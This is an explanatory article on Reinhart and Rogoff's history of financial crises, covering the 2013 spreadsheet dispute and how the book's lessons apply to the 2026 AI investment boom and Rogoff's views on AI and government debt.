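# Reinhart and Rogoff's "This Time Is Different" and claims of AI exceptionalism

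## What the book found and what "this time is different" means

*This Time Is Different: Eight Centuries of Financial Folly* is a statistical history of financial crises by the American economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. Princeton University Press published it in September 2009, a year after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and it became a best seller. In *They Did Their Homework (800 Years of It)*, Rampell (2010) put its sales at nearly 100,000 copies within ten months. The title ironically repeats what people say in a boom when someone reminds them how earlier booms ended.

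Commentators now quote the title to dispute two easily confused claims about artificial intelligence. One is that, unlike past booms, the boom in AI investment will not end in a crash. The other is AI exceptionalism, the claim that AI differs so much from earlier technologies that their history is a poor guide to it. An AI exceptionalist can still expect AI shares to crash.

The phrase "this time is different" is older than the book. Kliesen (2010), in a review also titled *This Time Is Different*, recalls the investor Sir John Templeton calling these the "four most expensive words in the English language", and allows that Templeton may not have been the first to say them. Many people who quote the phrase have probably never read the evidence. Odlyzko, in another review titled *This Time Is Different*, doubted that most buyers read much past the preface and preamble. The next 200 or so pages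 cover sources and definitions, and anyone who wants to apply the book to something new needs the definitions.

### Sixty-six countries, five kinds of crisis

Rogoff became chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, in 2001, and hired Reinhart as his deputy. They began the book around 2003. Good histories of financial panics already existed, Charles Kindleberger's above all, but they were narratives. Reinhart and Rogoff wanted quantitative evidence, which meant finding numbers nobody had collected. In a public talk, Carnegie Council's *This Time Is Different* (2009), Rogoff recalled working on Argentina and Brazil at the IMF with figures only for what each government owed to foreigners. Debts to their own citizens turned out to be of the same order of magnitude.

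The finished data set covers 66 countries that produce about 90% of world output. "Eight centuries" slightly overstates its span, because the core of the analysis, as Kliesen points out, begins in 1800. Some records of coinage do go back to the thirteenth century, and *This Time is Different* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2008), the paper that introduced the data, starts its list of defaults with Edward III of England, who failed to repay Italian lenders in 1340.

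Reinhart and Rogoff (2009), in *This Time It’s Different*, the book's first chapter, define a financial crisis as any of these:

- A government default. The government misses a payment of interest or principal, or makes its creditors accept worse terms than they originally agreed. The creditors may be foreign or domestic.
- A banking crisis. A run on deposits ends in the closure, merger or state takeover of one or more banks. If there is no run, an important institution closes, merges or needs large-scale government help, and others follow it.
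- A currency crash, meaning a fall of 15% or more in a year against the dollar or another anchor currency.
- A currency debasement. In the age of metal coins this was a cut of 5% or more in their metal content; the modern version is a new currency that replaces a much-depreciated old one.
- A burst of inflation of 20% or more in a year.

The cut-offs are judgements. In earlier work on the period since 1945, Reinhart and Rogoff had used an inflation threshold of 40%. They lowered it to 20% in this book because median inflation before the First World War was below 1% a year, so a much smaller rise in prices came as a shock. They report that their main conclusions about inflation also hold with a threshold of 15% or 25%.

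A stock-market crash is not one of the five events on the list, so an investor can lose a fortune in a crash without any of the five taking place. A bubble is a rise in asset prices well beyond what later earnings can justify, usually followed by a crash. In the book, bubbles matter mostly because they often come before banking crises. Reinhart and Rogoff cover share-price crashes in a late chapter and leave property crashes to future research because long runs of house-price data are scarce.

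### The syndrome

Reinhart and Rogoff define the this-time-is-different syndrome as the conviction that financial crises "happen to other people in other countries at other times". People with the syndrome believe that they are smarter than those other people and have learned from past mistakes. They conclude that "the old rules of valuation no longer apply" and that the present boom rests on good policy and new technology.

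Their showpiece is an advertisement from the *Saturday Evening Post* of September 14, 1929. Rampell describes it as a warning against speculative bubbles that made fun of some Frenchmen who had fallen for an eighteenth-century investment scheme. According to the ad, modern shareholders had better information and could avoid such schemes: "How different the position of the investor today!" The stock market crashed a month later. The copywriter knew some financial history and offered that knowledge as a reason to feel safe.

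Two of the first chapter's five longer examples come from Latin America. In the 1970s commodity prices were high, real interest rates were low, and Western banks were lending out the money that oil exporters had deposited with them. Latin America had seen almost no new defaults for a generation. Officials and economists also trusted the loans because individual banks now held large blocks of debt, which gave them every incentive to check how borrowers spent the money, while the defaulters of the 1930s had owed money to scattered bondholders. Then the rich countries' central banks raised interest rates sharply to bring down inflation. Most of the loans had rates that moved with short-term rates, so the cost of servicing them jumped just as commodity prices were collapsing, some by 70% or more. Mexico defaulted in August 1982 (the chapter prints 1983), and well over a dozen other large developing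 economies followed.

When lending to the region picked up again in the early 1990s, it came mainly through bonds, and investors reversed the old argument. They now considered bonds the safe form of debt, because no government could renegotiate with so many bondholders and so none would dare to default. Mexico's finances collapsed in December 1994, and Argentina defaulted on more than $95 billion in 2001.

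Much of what people believed in these booms was true. Commodity prices were high in the 1970s. East Asian governments in the mid-1990s had sound budgets, high household savings and fast growth up to the currency collapses of 1997. Their mistake was to conclude from such facts that a crisis could not happen.

### From borrowing to panic

The booms differ in their details but follow much the same order. First, households, companies, banks or governments borrow heavily, often from abroad. Reinhart and Rogoff (2013), in *Banking Crises*, found that credit booms, large inflows of foreign capital and asset-price bubbles typically precede severe, or systemic, banking crises in both rich and poor countries.

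The borrowed money pushes up the price of houses and shares, and their owners can then borrow more against them. At the Carnegie Council, Reinhart gave the example of American mortgage lending in the 2000s. Lenders who expected house prices to keep rising saw little need for borrowers to have a reliable income, because the house secured the loan.

By this stage prices look odd by any past standard, and someone offers a theory to justify them. Before 2008, the American theory combined globalization, the technology boom, better central banking and securitization (bundling loans together and selling them to investors). In Britain, Gordon Brown repeatedly claimed as finance minister to have built a framework that would end boom and bust, according to The American Interest's review of the book. Rogoff's view is that capable people accept such theories because incoming money makes everything look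 better than it is. Shares and houses look like good investments and interest rates seem low, which hides the underlying weaknesses.

Then some lenders lose confidence, perhaps after interest rates rise or commodity prices fall, and refuse to renew their loans. Borrowers sell assets to raise cash, which pushes prices down and weakens everyone else who borrowed against the same kind of asset. The government usually then takes on much of the private debt.

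Nobody can predict the date of that loss of confidence with much precision, mainly because of short-term debt, which Rogoff called a unifying theme of currency, government-debt and banking crises. A bank might, for example, make ten-year loans at 5% with money it borrows at 2% for three months at a time. It earns the difference as long as its own lenders keep renewing, which they have to do about forty times before the ten-year loans fall due. Each lender is happy to renew if the others will. But a lender who expects the others to pull out should do so first, because the bank cannot call in its ten-year loans to repay everybody at once. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, and the bank's loans may be equally sound in both cases.

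An observer who sees heavy short-term debt can infer that a panic is possible, but very little about when it might happen. In *This Time Is Different*, Reinhart and Rogoff picture a heavily indebted economy with its back to a cliff edge, where it may stay for many years before some chance event sends it over. Their own record on the 2008 crisis fits this. They compared the United States with earlier postwar crises and found the same booms in house prices and credit and the same heavy borrowing from abroad. It was a good call, made while the stock market was still doing well, but they made the comparison in late 2007, when the market for subprime mortgages (home loans to risky borrowers) was already in trouble.

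### How common crises are, and how bad

Reinhart and Rogoff found that government default is common. They call repeated default by the same country serial default, and they found it in the histories of countries now considered safe. France defaulted nine times between 1500 and 1800. Spain holds the record, with 13, 14 or 15 defaults in Reinhart and Rogoff's differing tallies. Nigeria defaulted five times between its independence in 1960 and 2006, and Greece has spent about half its independent history in default.

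The defaults have come in five waves since 1800, separated by lulls of ten or twenty years. Reinhart and Rogoff blame these lulls for the illusion that the problem has gone away. Nearly half of the world's independent countries were in default at once at the worst moments, between the 1820s and 1840s and again between the 1930s and early 1950s. But Reinhart and Rogoff overstate their own data when they write that virtually every country has defaulted at least once on foreign creditors. Their list marks 16 of 66 countries, including Canada, Australia and the United States, as never having done so. The United States counts as a defaulter only because they class its 1933 cut in the gold content of the dollar as a default on domestic debt.

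Countries eventually outgrow default but not banking crises, a finding that Rogoff said had surprised him and Reinhart. In *Banking Crises*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2008) found that such crises have been about as frequent in high-income countries as in middle- and low-income ones, from Denmark's panic during the Napoleonic Wars to the subprime crisis. They counted 18 major banking crises in the developed world between 1945 and the subprime crisis, and identified the five worst as Spain in 1977, Norway in 1987, Finland and Sweden in 1991, and Japan in 1992.

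In *The Aftermath of Financial Crises*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2009) then measured what follows a severe banking crisis and found that outcomes were, on average, very bad. They combined those five cases with eight from Asia and Latin America between 1997 and 2001 and two older ones for which house prices survive, Norway in 1899 and the United States in 1929.

| | Average change | Average duration |
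|---|---|---|
| House prices, adjusted for inflation | down 35.5% | 6 years |
| Share prices, adjusted for inflation | down 55.9% | 3.4 years |
| Output per person | down 9.3% | 1.9 years |
| Unemployment rate | up 7 percentage points | 4.8 years |
| Government debt, adjusted for inflation | up 86% | first 3 years after the crisis |

The debt figure comes from a slightly different set of 13 postwar crises, and it measures growth in the amount owed, not debt as a share of the economy. Bank bailouts account for less of that growth than most people assume. Debt also grows because tax revenue collapses in a long recession and governments often spend heavily to fight it.

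These averages cover only severe banking crises, come from a small sample, and differ widely from individual cases. House prices fell by 50 to 60% in Finland, Colombia, the Philippines and Hong Kong. American unemployment rose by more than 20 points after 1929, far more than in any postwar case. Kliesen reports Reinhart and Rogoff's argument that falling house prices lead to much worse banking crises than falling share prices do, and suggests this may be why the American recession of 2001, which followed a collapse in technology shares, was fairly mild.

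Banking crises are harder to date than missed debt payments. Reinhart and Rogoff warned that their method could date a banking crisis too late, because trouble usually starts well before a bank closes, or too early, because the worst may still be to come. On the web page that holds the book's data, also titled *This Time Is Different*, Rogoff adds that the printed appendix of banking crises does not separate systemic crises from milder ones, and he refers readers to the spreadsheets for that distinction. Counting every entry in the appendix as a crisis on the scale of 2008 would make severe crises look more common than they are.

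Baron's later *Identifying Banking Crises* measures the severity of a crisis by the fall in bank share prices, using data from 46 countries. Reinhart and Rogoff had considered bank share prices a logical indicator but set them aside for lack of long records. Monthly prices allow crises to be dated more precisely. They also show that bank shares fall before other shares in modern crises, whereas they fell after other shares in the nineteenth century.

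### The 2013 spreadsheet dispute

The spreadsheet mistake that many people half remember is in "Growth in a Time of Debt", a short paper Reinhart and Rogoff published in 2010, after the book. The paper is about whether economies grow more slowly when their governments owe a great deal. Correcting the error changes none of the book's crisis dates or aftermath averages.

For the paper, Reinhart and Rogoff sorted the yearly records of twenty advanced economies into four groups by the ratio of public debt to GDP. They reported that since the Second World War, growth had averaged −0.1% a year where debt exceeded 90% of GDP, compared with roughly 3 to 4% in the other groups. Politicians who wanted to cut public spending cited the result, including the American congressman Paul Ryan and the European commissioner Olli Rehn.

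In April 2013 Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, economists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, reworked Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet and got average growth of 2.2% at high debt instead of −0.1%. They found that a formula had left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark, the first five countries alphabetically. They also objected that the spreadsheet lacked some early postwar years when high debt had coincided with fast growth, and that Reinhart and Rogoff had averaged each country's growth before averaging across countries, so one year in one country could count as much as decades in another. The clearest case was New Zealand, whose figure of −7.6% came from a single year, 1951. With the missing years included, its average was 2.6%.

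In *Errata*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) conceded the formula error and thanked their critics for finding it. Elsewhere they rejected the charge of selective omission "in the strongest terms". They said they had only just added the early New Zealand figures and had not yet vetted them, and they defended their way of averaging as perfectly natural. They also complained that the critics had ignored their medians, which had never shown growth near zero, and their longer sample, which went back to the 1800s.

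Fixing the formula and a few blank cells raises average postwar growth at debt above 90% of GDP only to 0.3%. Adding New Zealand's missing years raises it to 2.0% using the source that shows a boom there in 1951, or 1.0% using the source that shows a slump. An average that changes by a full point depending on the source used for one small country was a poor basis for budget decisions. The milder claim, that high debt is associated with slower growth, has held up better. In the corrected figures, median postwar growth is 1.9% or 2.5% in the most indebted group, compared with 2.9% in the next group down and 4.2% in the least indebted. These figures cannot show whether high debt slows growth or slow growth increases debt.

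## The AI investment boom measured against past booms

Most critics of the AI boom accept that the technology is real. They point out that railways and the internet were real too, and that investors in both still spent far more than the new businesses could pay back. They argue that people who expect AI to be the exception are repeating what investors told themselves before earlier crashes.

The critics often make this argument without Reinhart and Rogoff's data. Satell (2026), in *The AI “New Era” Illusion*, uses neither the book nor the phrase "this time is different". Satell, who writes and lectures on innovation, quotes the financial journalist Alexander Dana Noyes on the boom before the Panic of 1907, when investors assumed that "old rules and principles and precedents of finance were obsolete". This is almost exactly the belief that Reinhart and Rogoff call the this-time-is-different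 syndrome. Satell argues that it draws money to weak companies and frauds as well as to innovators, and that when the weak companies and frauds fail, they bring down everyone else. Adrian Cox, a strategist at Deutsche Bank, does use the phrase. According to 张, in *人工智能70年*, Cox acknowledged in August 2026 that some people may say this time is different, and replied with the record of AI's booms and slumps since 1956.

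In *A Cold Shower for the AI Mania*, Rajan (2026), who succeeded Rogoff as chief economist of the IMF, looks for weak points in the AI supply chain and argues very little from history. Faster chips could make the equipment in existing data centers lose value before its owners have recovered the cost. Models could stop improving, or local governments could block construction. No AI company has so far kept a lead over its rivals, which makes it hard to see who will earn the profits that would justify the spending. Rajan expects AI to pay off eventually, but doubts that every provider will survive, especially those with debts to service.

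The economist Paul Krugman relies more on the past. AI is radically new, Krugman (2026), in *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, concedes, so nobody can be certain that historical patterns will apply: "But they probably will." His main evidence is the "Buffett indicator", the total value of American shares divided by GDP. At the end of September 2026 it stood well above its dot-com peak, and AI-related companies made up almost half of the S&P 500 index of large American companies. (The indicator has a known weakness. American companies earn a lot abroad, and those profits support share prices without adding to American GDP.)

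Krugman says that much faster economic growth or a large shift of income from wages to profits could justify such prices. But today's leading AI companies would also have to collect those profits. Krugman doubts they will, because Chinese models that anyone can download deliver most of the performance at a fraction of the cost. This is the critics' hardest argument to answer, since it holds even if AI proves as transformative as its promoters expect.

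### Why a history of crises cannot give the odds

Satell's main historical examples, the booms before 1907, 2000 and 2008, all ended in crashes, as did the examples Reinhart and Rogoff use to illustrate the syndrome. A history of crises leaves out booms that ended quietly, so it cannot show how often booms end in a crisis.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 30 out of 100 booms crashed, and that people said "this time is different" in all 30 of those and in 50 of the 70 that ended well.

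| | Crashed | Did not crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People said it | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Nobody said it | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

People said the phrase in 80 booms, and 30 of those, or 37.5%, ended in a crash. The base rate, meaning the share of all comparable booms that crash, is 30%, so hearing the phrase should raise an observer's estimate of the chance of a crash by only 7.5 percentage points. Someone who studies only the crashes finds the phrase in all 30 and mistakes it for a strong warning sign.

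The chance of a crash after people say "this time is different" depends on how often they also say it in booms that end well, which a list of crises doesn't include. If people said it in 30 booms that crashed and in only 10 of 70 that ended well, the chance would be 30 out of 40, or 75%.

Failed warnings also tend to drop out of the record. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, gave Krugman (2026) an example of his own in *bubbel trubbel*. In April 2017, Furman decided that Tesla was a bubble because investors valued it above Ford and General Motors although it made fewer than 100,000 cars a year. The shares have since risen by about 2,000% and would have to fall by about 95% to return to their April 2017 price.

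### Counting booms

To estimate how often booms end in crashes, a researcher has to select booms by a rule that ignores how they ended. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019) did this for American industries between 1926 and 2014. They looked for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the wider market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases, and in 21 of them the shares fell by 40% or more within the next two years.

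A crash followed about one in five price rises of 50%, and about four in five rises of 150%. Yet average returns after these run-ups were not unusually low, because the industries that escaped a crash did well enough to make up for the others. A high risk of a crash therefore does not prove that prices were too high. Furman similarly argued that a fairly small chance of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, taking over a huge part of the economy is enough to justify its valuation.

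Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, report worse odds for buildout booms, the technology booms that need heavy spending on physical plant. Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found some 200 such booms. Three in four ended in a bust, including those in British bicycle making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. In those busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

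AI needs data centers and power stations, so Gildea's group is the closer match, but it is also easier to doubt. Greenwood, Shleifer and You used stock-market records that cover both successes and failures. A researcher who goes back three hundred years depends more on what people thought worth writing down. Ruined investors get more attention than satisfied ones, so the true share of busts may well be lower than three in four.

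Deutsche Bank's analysts looked at 19 technologies from the past 200 years, from railways to semiconductors, and tested for five warning signs in share prices. 财联社's *AI股大幅回撤逼近？* (2026), a Chinese news agency's account of the study, lists three that AI has set off:

- The leading AI shares have doubled in two years.
- They have beaten the rest of the market by at least 50% over the same period.
- The price of shares relative to ten years of average earnings is more than 1.5 times its own 20-year average.

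In earlier cycles with three signs, the median fall from peak to trough was 67%. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the first two signs largely measure the same thing. Shares that double will usually have beaten the market by a wide margin. The median also comes from a small sample, only some of 19 technologies. The analysts wrote, in a passage quoted by Werther (2026) in *Achtung*, that more signs have meant a greater likelihood of a steep fall, but that history does not necessarily point to an imminent one.

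They also found that shares tied to earlier information technologies typically stopped outperforming the market about 5.4 years after the technology's launch, and lost half of their lead between the fifth and tenth years. Counting from OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the AI boom is four years old.

The Bank for International Settlements' *Progress and peril* (2026) compares the AI boom with four precedents: the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the late 1920s and the dot-com boom. In each, a real breakthrough attracted more capital than commercial returns could justify, investment then fell, and a recession followed. But these are four famous busts rather than a full count of booms, so they illustrate what a bust looks like but can't be used to estimate how likely one is.

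The chance of a steep fall is about a half in one count of past booms and about three quarters in the other, but neither count applies neatly to AI. On Deutsche Bank's figures, AI shares pass Greenwood, Shleifer and You's 50% threshold but not necessarily their 100% one, and the odds of a steep fall are very different at the two levels. Even so, the counts support the critics much better than the phrase "this time is different" does.

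### Who lent the money

A crash in AI shares would not by itself be a financial crisis in Reinhart and Rogoff's sense. Their work suggests asking who has borrowed and from whom.

When share prices fall, shareholders are poorer, but nobody owes anybody the lost money. A bank's losses spread further. Suppose a bank has lent out $100, of which $92 came from depositors and other lenders and $8 from its owners. If borrowers fail to repay $4, the owners' stake halves to $4. To get that stake back to 8% of its loans without raising new money, the bank has to cut its lending from $96 to $50. Borrowers who had nothing to do with the losses can no longer get credit, so they cut jobs and investment. The losses in 2000 fell mainly on shareholders, and the recession that followed was fairly mild, whereas the losses in 2008 fell on banks and other heavily indebted lenders.

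Technology booms can produce the second kind of bust. Nineteenth-century American railroads borrowed heavily to build new lines, as EconoFact recounts. When investors stopped buying their bonds, many railroads went bankrupt and brought down one of New York's biggest banks, and the panic of 1873 followed.

The economic historian Brad DeLong has argued that an AI crash would resemble the crash of 2000 as long as shareholders and venture capitalists, rather than lenders, provide the overwhelming share of the money. That condition has weakened. Jared Bernstein, a former White House economist, began warning of a bubble in October 2025. He told Krugman that companies were then paying for much of the spending out of cash flow, but that borrowing has since become an added worry. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter 2026) reports that the five largest American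 technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and that forecasts for 2026 are roughly double that. BIS found that such commitments were outpacing the earnings and free cash flow of the hyperscalers, the biggest data-center operators.

The BIS warns that many smaller borrowers along the supply chain depend on the hyperscalers' spending and could struggle to service their debts if the hyperscalers cut back. Outsiders also find it hard to trace who is exposed to whom, because much of the money moves through private, often circular deals whose terms the companies seldom fully disclose.

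"Circular" refers to deals in which a supplier funds its own customer. A chip maker might invest $10 billion in an AI company, which then agrees to buy $10 billion of chips. The chip maker can report strong sales, but if the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer. The BIS estimates that such deals make up a sizeable share of the sector's financing and expected revenue.

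Long purchase contracts tie companies together in a similar way. Electricity and advanced chips are in short supply, so AI companies are signing contracts years ahead to secure capacity. According to BIS, this leaves them more exposed if demand is lower than expected. Their suppliers may be relying on those contracts to build and borrow, and would be in trouble if the buyers could not pay.

*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models why companies might spend too much even when each acts sensibly. If a few winners will take most of the revenue, every company has a reason to build early and on a large scale, although they cannot all win. Under cautious assumptions, companies in the model invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society. Debt makes the bust worse, because specialized AI hardware sells for little when many owners have to sell at once. But the model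 assumes that a few companies will dominate. If Rajan is right that nobody can hold a lead, the dominant position they are competing for may not exist, and the money would be wasted for that reason instead.

It is hard to tell how exposed banks are to this lending. Part of it comes from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. BIS reports that these funds have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios, and that banks' exposure to the funds is growing and opaque. Some funds that cater to ordinary savers already face mounting withdrawal requests. Money that investors can ask to withdraw is the closest thing in this boom to the short-term debt that Reinhart and Rogoff worry about most, whereas bondholders generally have to wait for repayment until their bonds fall due. On this evidence, the AI boom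 still looks more like 2000 than 2008, but less so than it did a year ago.

### Paying customers and rich backers

The best argument against a bust is that customers are already paying. Companies in past booms got into trouble by building ahead of demand, and Warren and Gildea say AI companies have not done this so far. They estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service.

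That estimate leaves out future data centers. Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue has to grow by 64% a year, to about 2.7 times its starting level after two years, to cover the data centers that companies have committed to for that period. Companies have some room to adjust because they can still cancel orders for chips that have not been delivered. Circular financing is a further reason for caution. When an AI company pays its computing bill with a supplier's investment, the added revenue is not evidence of demand from outside the industry.

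The main spenders are also old and profitable companies. A company like Amazon or Microsoft can survive a large loss that would bankrupt a start-up. Krugman told Furman and Bernstein that he sees little of the popular mania of the late 1990s, when bars showed financial news instead of sports. Wachter and Wachter, however, write that even the five largest firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending.

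Rich backers do not always bear the losses either. Hyperscalers increasingly have other companies build data centers and then rent them on long leases, but according to the BIS these leases contain exit clauses. If demand disappoints, a hyperscaler may be able to end its lease, leaving the builder and its lenders with a half-empty data center.

### The fall in autumn 2026

AI shares began to fall sharply in October 2026. Krugman (2026) reports in *After the Bubble Bursts* that by November 8 hyperscaler shares were 27% below their peak and the cost of insuring AI companies' bonds against default had soared. That fall in share prices is well short of the 40% that Greenwood, Shleifer and You count as a crash. Krugman thinks that if a bubble is bursting, a recession is almost certain, and probably a worse one than after the dot-com boom. His view is plausible partly because American households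 now hold more of their wealth in shares than they did then, so a crash would cut their spending more.

At the start of December the damage was still mostly confined to share prices. Deutsche Bank's analysts found that the leading AI shares, even after the fall, cost twice as much as two years earlier. They saw almost none of the bankruptcies, forced mergers and nationalizations that marked earlier shake-outs. A recession or a shortage of funding usually set off those shake-outs, and the analysts expected neither soon.

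The outcome of the dot-com bust also looked uncertain at this stage. In Krugman's comparison, the bust's first decline was about as large as the fall in AI shares up to late November. Prices then steadied for a while, but the Nasdaq index eventually lost 70%.

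## Kenneth Rogoff's own view of AI

Kenneth Rogoff expects the AI boom to end in a painful crash. He also thinks AI will change society more than the printing press did, so anyone who quotes his book's title to dismiss the technology disagrees with him.

Rogoff's optimism about computers comes partly from chess, which he played at grandmaster level. In a September 2025 interview, *Economist Sees Warning Signs Amid The Stock Market Rally* (Oliver Wyman Forum), he recalled a 2012 Oxford debate with Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to an IBM computer in 1997. Kasparov and others argued that invention was drying up and growth would stay slow. Rogoff replied that computers had made astounding progress in chess, and asked why the same would not happen elsewhere. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it was weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, but his guess has held up well.

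In the same interview Rogoff called AI "bigger than the printing press" in the long run and warned investors, "Don't confuse the market with growth." He thought they might be repeating their mistake of nearly 20 years earlier, when most dismissed signs of a housing bubble. The economy can grow fast while AI shares do badly if, as Krugman suspects, cheap Chinese models keep today's leading companies from making the profits. In the short term Rogoff expected AI to disrupt work more than globalization had, and angry voters to support policies that hurt growth.

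### Will AI pay off government debt?

Several of Rogoff's columns and interviews attack the idea that AI will make economies grow fast enough to rescue governments from their debts. This is the closest AI parallel to the book's own subject, since government default is one of its five kinds of crisis. The idea's most prominent supporter is the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. In August 2026, after American debt had passed $40 trillion, Rogoff, in *Kenneth Rogoff warns that fiddling with bond maturities won't save the US*, complained that Bessent had dismissed worries about it by promising spectacular growth. Bessent then told a meeting of the G20 countries that growth was the only way out of debt, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Can AI Help the U.S. ‘Grow’ Its Way Out of Debt?*

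Rogoff told the Oliver Wyman Forum that politicians had justified huge peacetime deficits by assuming interest rates would stay low forever, which made debt "a free lunch". The inflation-adjusted return on ten-year American government bonds then rose from about −1% to about 2%. In Conversations with Tyler's *Kenneth Rogoff on Monetary Moves, Fiscal Gambits, and Classical Chess* (2025), recorded that April, he connected the assumption to the theme of *This Time Is Different*, that people look at five or ten good years and expect them to continue. Faith in AI has now replaced faith in low rates as a reason not to worry about debt, much as lenders to Latin America once trusted bank loans and later trusted bonds.

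Rogoff made his main case in two columns. The first, *Will AI pay off the West’s debts?*, appeared shortly before New York's November 2025 mayoral election, and he answered that "no one should bet the farm on it". He expects AI to raise the share of income that goes to owners of capital, as profits and other returns, and to lower the share that workers earn. Capital is harder to tax than wages because its owners are fewer, have political power, and can move their money abroad. Tax revenue would therefore grow more slowly than the economy.

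*Kenneth Rogoff doubts that AI technology's contribution to tax revenues will outweigh its adjustment costs* (2026) added that politicians may spend whatever extra revenue arrives. Rogoff argued that rich countries could already have managed their finances better but chose not to, and that "being rich has never been an obstacle to going bankrupt". Adjusting to AI will also cost money, because office workers who lose their jobs will want help and an AI arms race could force up military budgets. He granted that the optimists "could be right", but thought AI was more likely to make deficits worse before they get better.

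The point about taxing capital is weaker than it looks, because Rogoff has suggested a way around it. *Thriving in Today's Age of Abundance* (Rogoff 2026) recommends a value-added tax like Europe's. This is a tax on consumption, so owners of capital pay it when they spend their money, and it is easier to pass than a wealth tax. The United States has no such tax, so Congress would have to create one. The point about politicians is a prediction, but their record in recent decades supports it.

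### The debt arithmetic

A government's debt ratio is its debt divided by the country's GDP. It changes each year by roughly this amount:

(interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio + deficit before interest

Interest adds to a government's debt, but economic growth can lower that debt relative to GDP. Jared Bernstein explained to Krugman in August 2026 that a government can keep replacing old debt with new without falling into a debt spiral if its economy grows faster than the interest rate. The size of the deficit also matters.

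The table applies the formula to a government with debt of 120% of GDP. The numbers are illustrative, and the interest and growth rates are adjusted for inflation.

| | Interest rate | Growth rate | Deficit before interest, % of GDP | Yearly change in debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 2% | 2% | 3 | up 3 points |
| AI raises growth | 2% | 4% | 3 | up 0.6 points |
| Interest rates rise too | 3.5% | 4% | 3 | up 2.4 points |
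| Tax revenue also lags | 3.5% | 4% | 3.75 | up 3.15 points |

In the second row, AI doubles the growth rate and almost stops the debt ratio from rising. If those rates lasted, the ratio would level off at 150%. In the third row, higher interest cancels three quarters of the improvement, and the ratio would level off only at 600%, which no government is likely to reach without a crisis.

The last row adds Rogoff's point about taxes. Suppose the government takes 30% of wages and 15% of capital income, and capital's share of income rises from 40% to 45%. Revenue falls from 24% to 23.25% of GDP, which adds 0.75 percentage points to the deficit. The debt ratio rises slightly faster than it did without AI, although the economy grows twice as fast.

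So a lot depends on whether AI raises interest rates. Rogoff told Conversations with Tyler flatly that it will. Economists usually expect an aging population to lower rates, because an extra machine earns less when there are fewer workers to operate it. If AI replaces the workers, extra machines need not earn less. AI companies are also borrowing heavily to build data centers, so they compete with governments for savings. *A Harvard Economist Says the Debt Reckoning Is Coming* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Rogoff named the AI buildout, geopolitical tension and populism among the forces raising bond yields. By then, the yield on 30-year American government bonds had passed 5.2%, not adjusted for inflation. With so many causes, nobody can say how much of that is due to AI.

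In October 2026 Rogoff put the problem more strongly. According to 东方财富网's *前IMF首席警告称：美国债务危机靠AI解决不了！* (2026), he said that when interest rates rise by a point, a government with debt above 100% of GDP may collect more revenue but will pay at least as much more in interest. A rough calculation supports him for the first few years. One point of interest on debt of 120% of GDP eventually costs 1.2% of GDP a year. If the government taxes a fifth of GDP, an extra point of annual growth brings in only 0.2% of GDP in the first year, so the added revenue needs about six years to catch up. It never catches up if politicians spend it first. However, existing bonds keep their interest rates until they fall due, so the higher cost arrives gradually.

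None of this rules out a rescue by explosive growth of roughly 30% a year. Even with interest at 10%, growth that fast would cut the debt ratio in the example by about 15 points in the first year. Rogoff's argument applies to a moderate AI boom, which is what most economists who study the budget have in mind. *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt* (Bove, 2026) reports economists' estimate of how much AI-driven productivity could save, along with warnings that longer lives, a shrinking workforce and an arms race could reduce the savings. Even the full $2.2 trillion is only about 5% of the present debt. *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* (Wolfers, 2026) adds that even the optimists are not forecasting growth as fast as the federal government needs.

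Carmen Reinhart is just as doubtful about growing out of debt in general. In an April 2025 interview about debt and currencies, she called the hope "aspirational" and noted that Japan has been trying for decades (Sablik 2025, *Carmen Reinhart*).

Rogoff expects the United States to have some kind of debt crisis, though he told CNBC, Ehsan's source, that it does not have to happen. The crisis could take the form of inflation or financial repression, in which a government holds interest rates below inflation so that savers bear the cost. In *哈佛经济学家Rogoff：美国需要一场“危机冲击”才能解决债务问题*, 杨 reports that Rogoff listed AI disruption and cyberwar among the shocks that might set it off. He is vague about the date here too, and said in the October interview that it might not happen for 15 years.

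### Safety before speed

In August 2026 Rogoff ranked safety above every other concern about AI, including jobs and inequality. He did so in *Kenneth Rogoff warns that the quest for AI dominance is driving governments*, a response to a security breach during a test of OpenAI's models. He still wrote of AI's "extraordinary promise" in medicine, food production and climate policy, and he assumed that the technology should advance, but questioned how fast and what downsides to accept.

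American AI companies' main objection to regulation is that it would let China win. Rogoff answers that China has repeatedly copied or stolen American breakthroughs. If it can keep doing this, the race never gives the United States a secure lead and only makes both countries' systems more dangerous. He also argues that governments can repeal a rule that proves too strict, but may be unable to undo the harm from releasing a powerful system too early.

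This does not fully answer the companies' argument, because a country that slowed down alone could still fall behind, even if its lead was never secure. Rogoff therefore calls for international cooperation modeled on Cold War nuclear arms control, but he does not say how the American and Chinese governments would check on each other.

Rogoff also draws on chess when he thinks about war. Computers showed that very aggressive moves, which human players had considered unreasonable, often win. He fears that if AI generals fight the same way and react faster than people can, every army will have to use them, and conflicts will escalate where human judgment might have kept the peace.

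### The Seoul lecture

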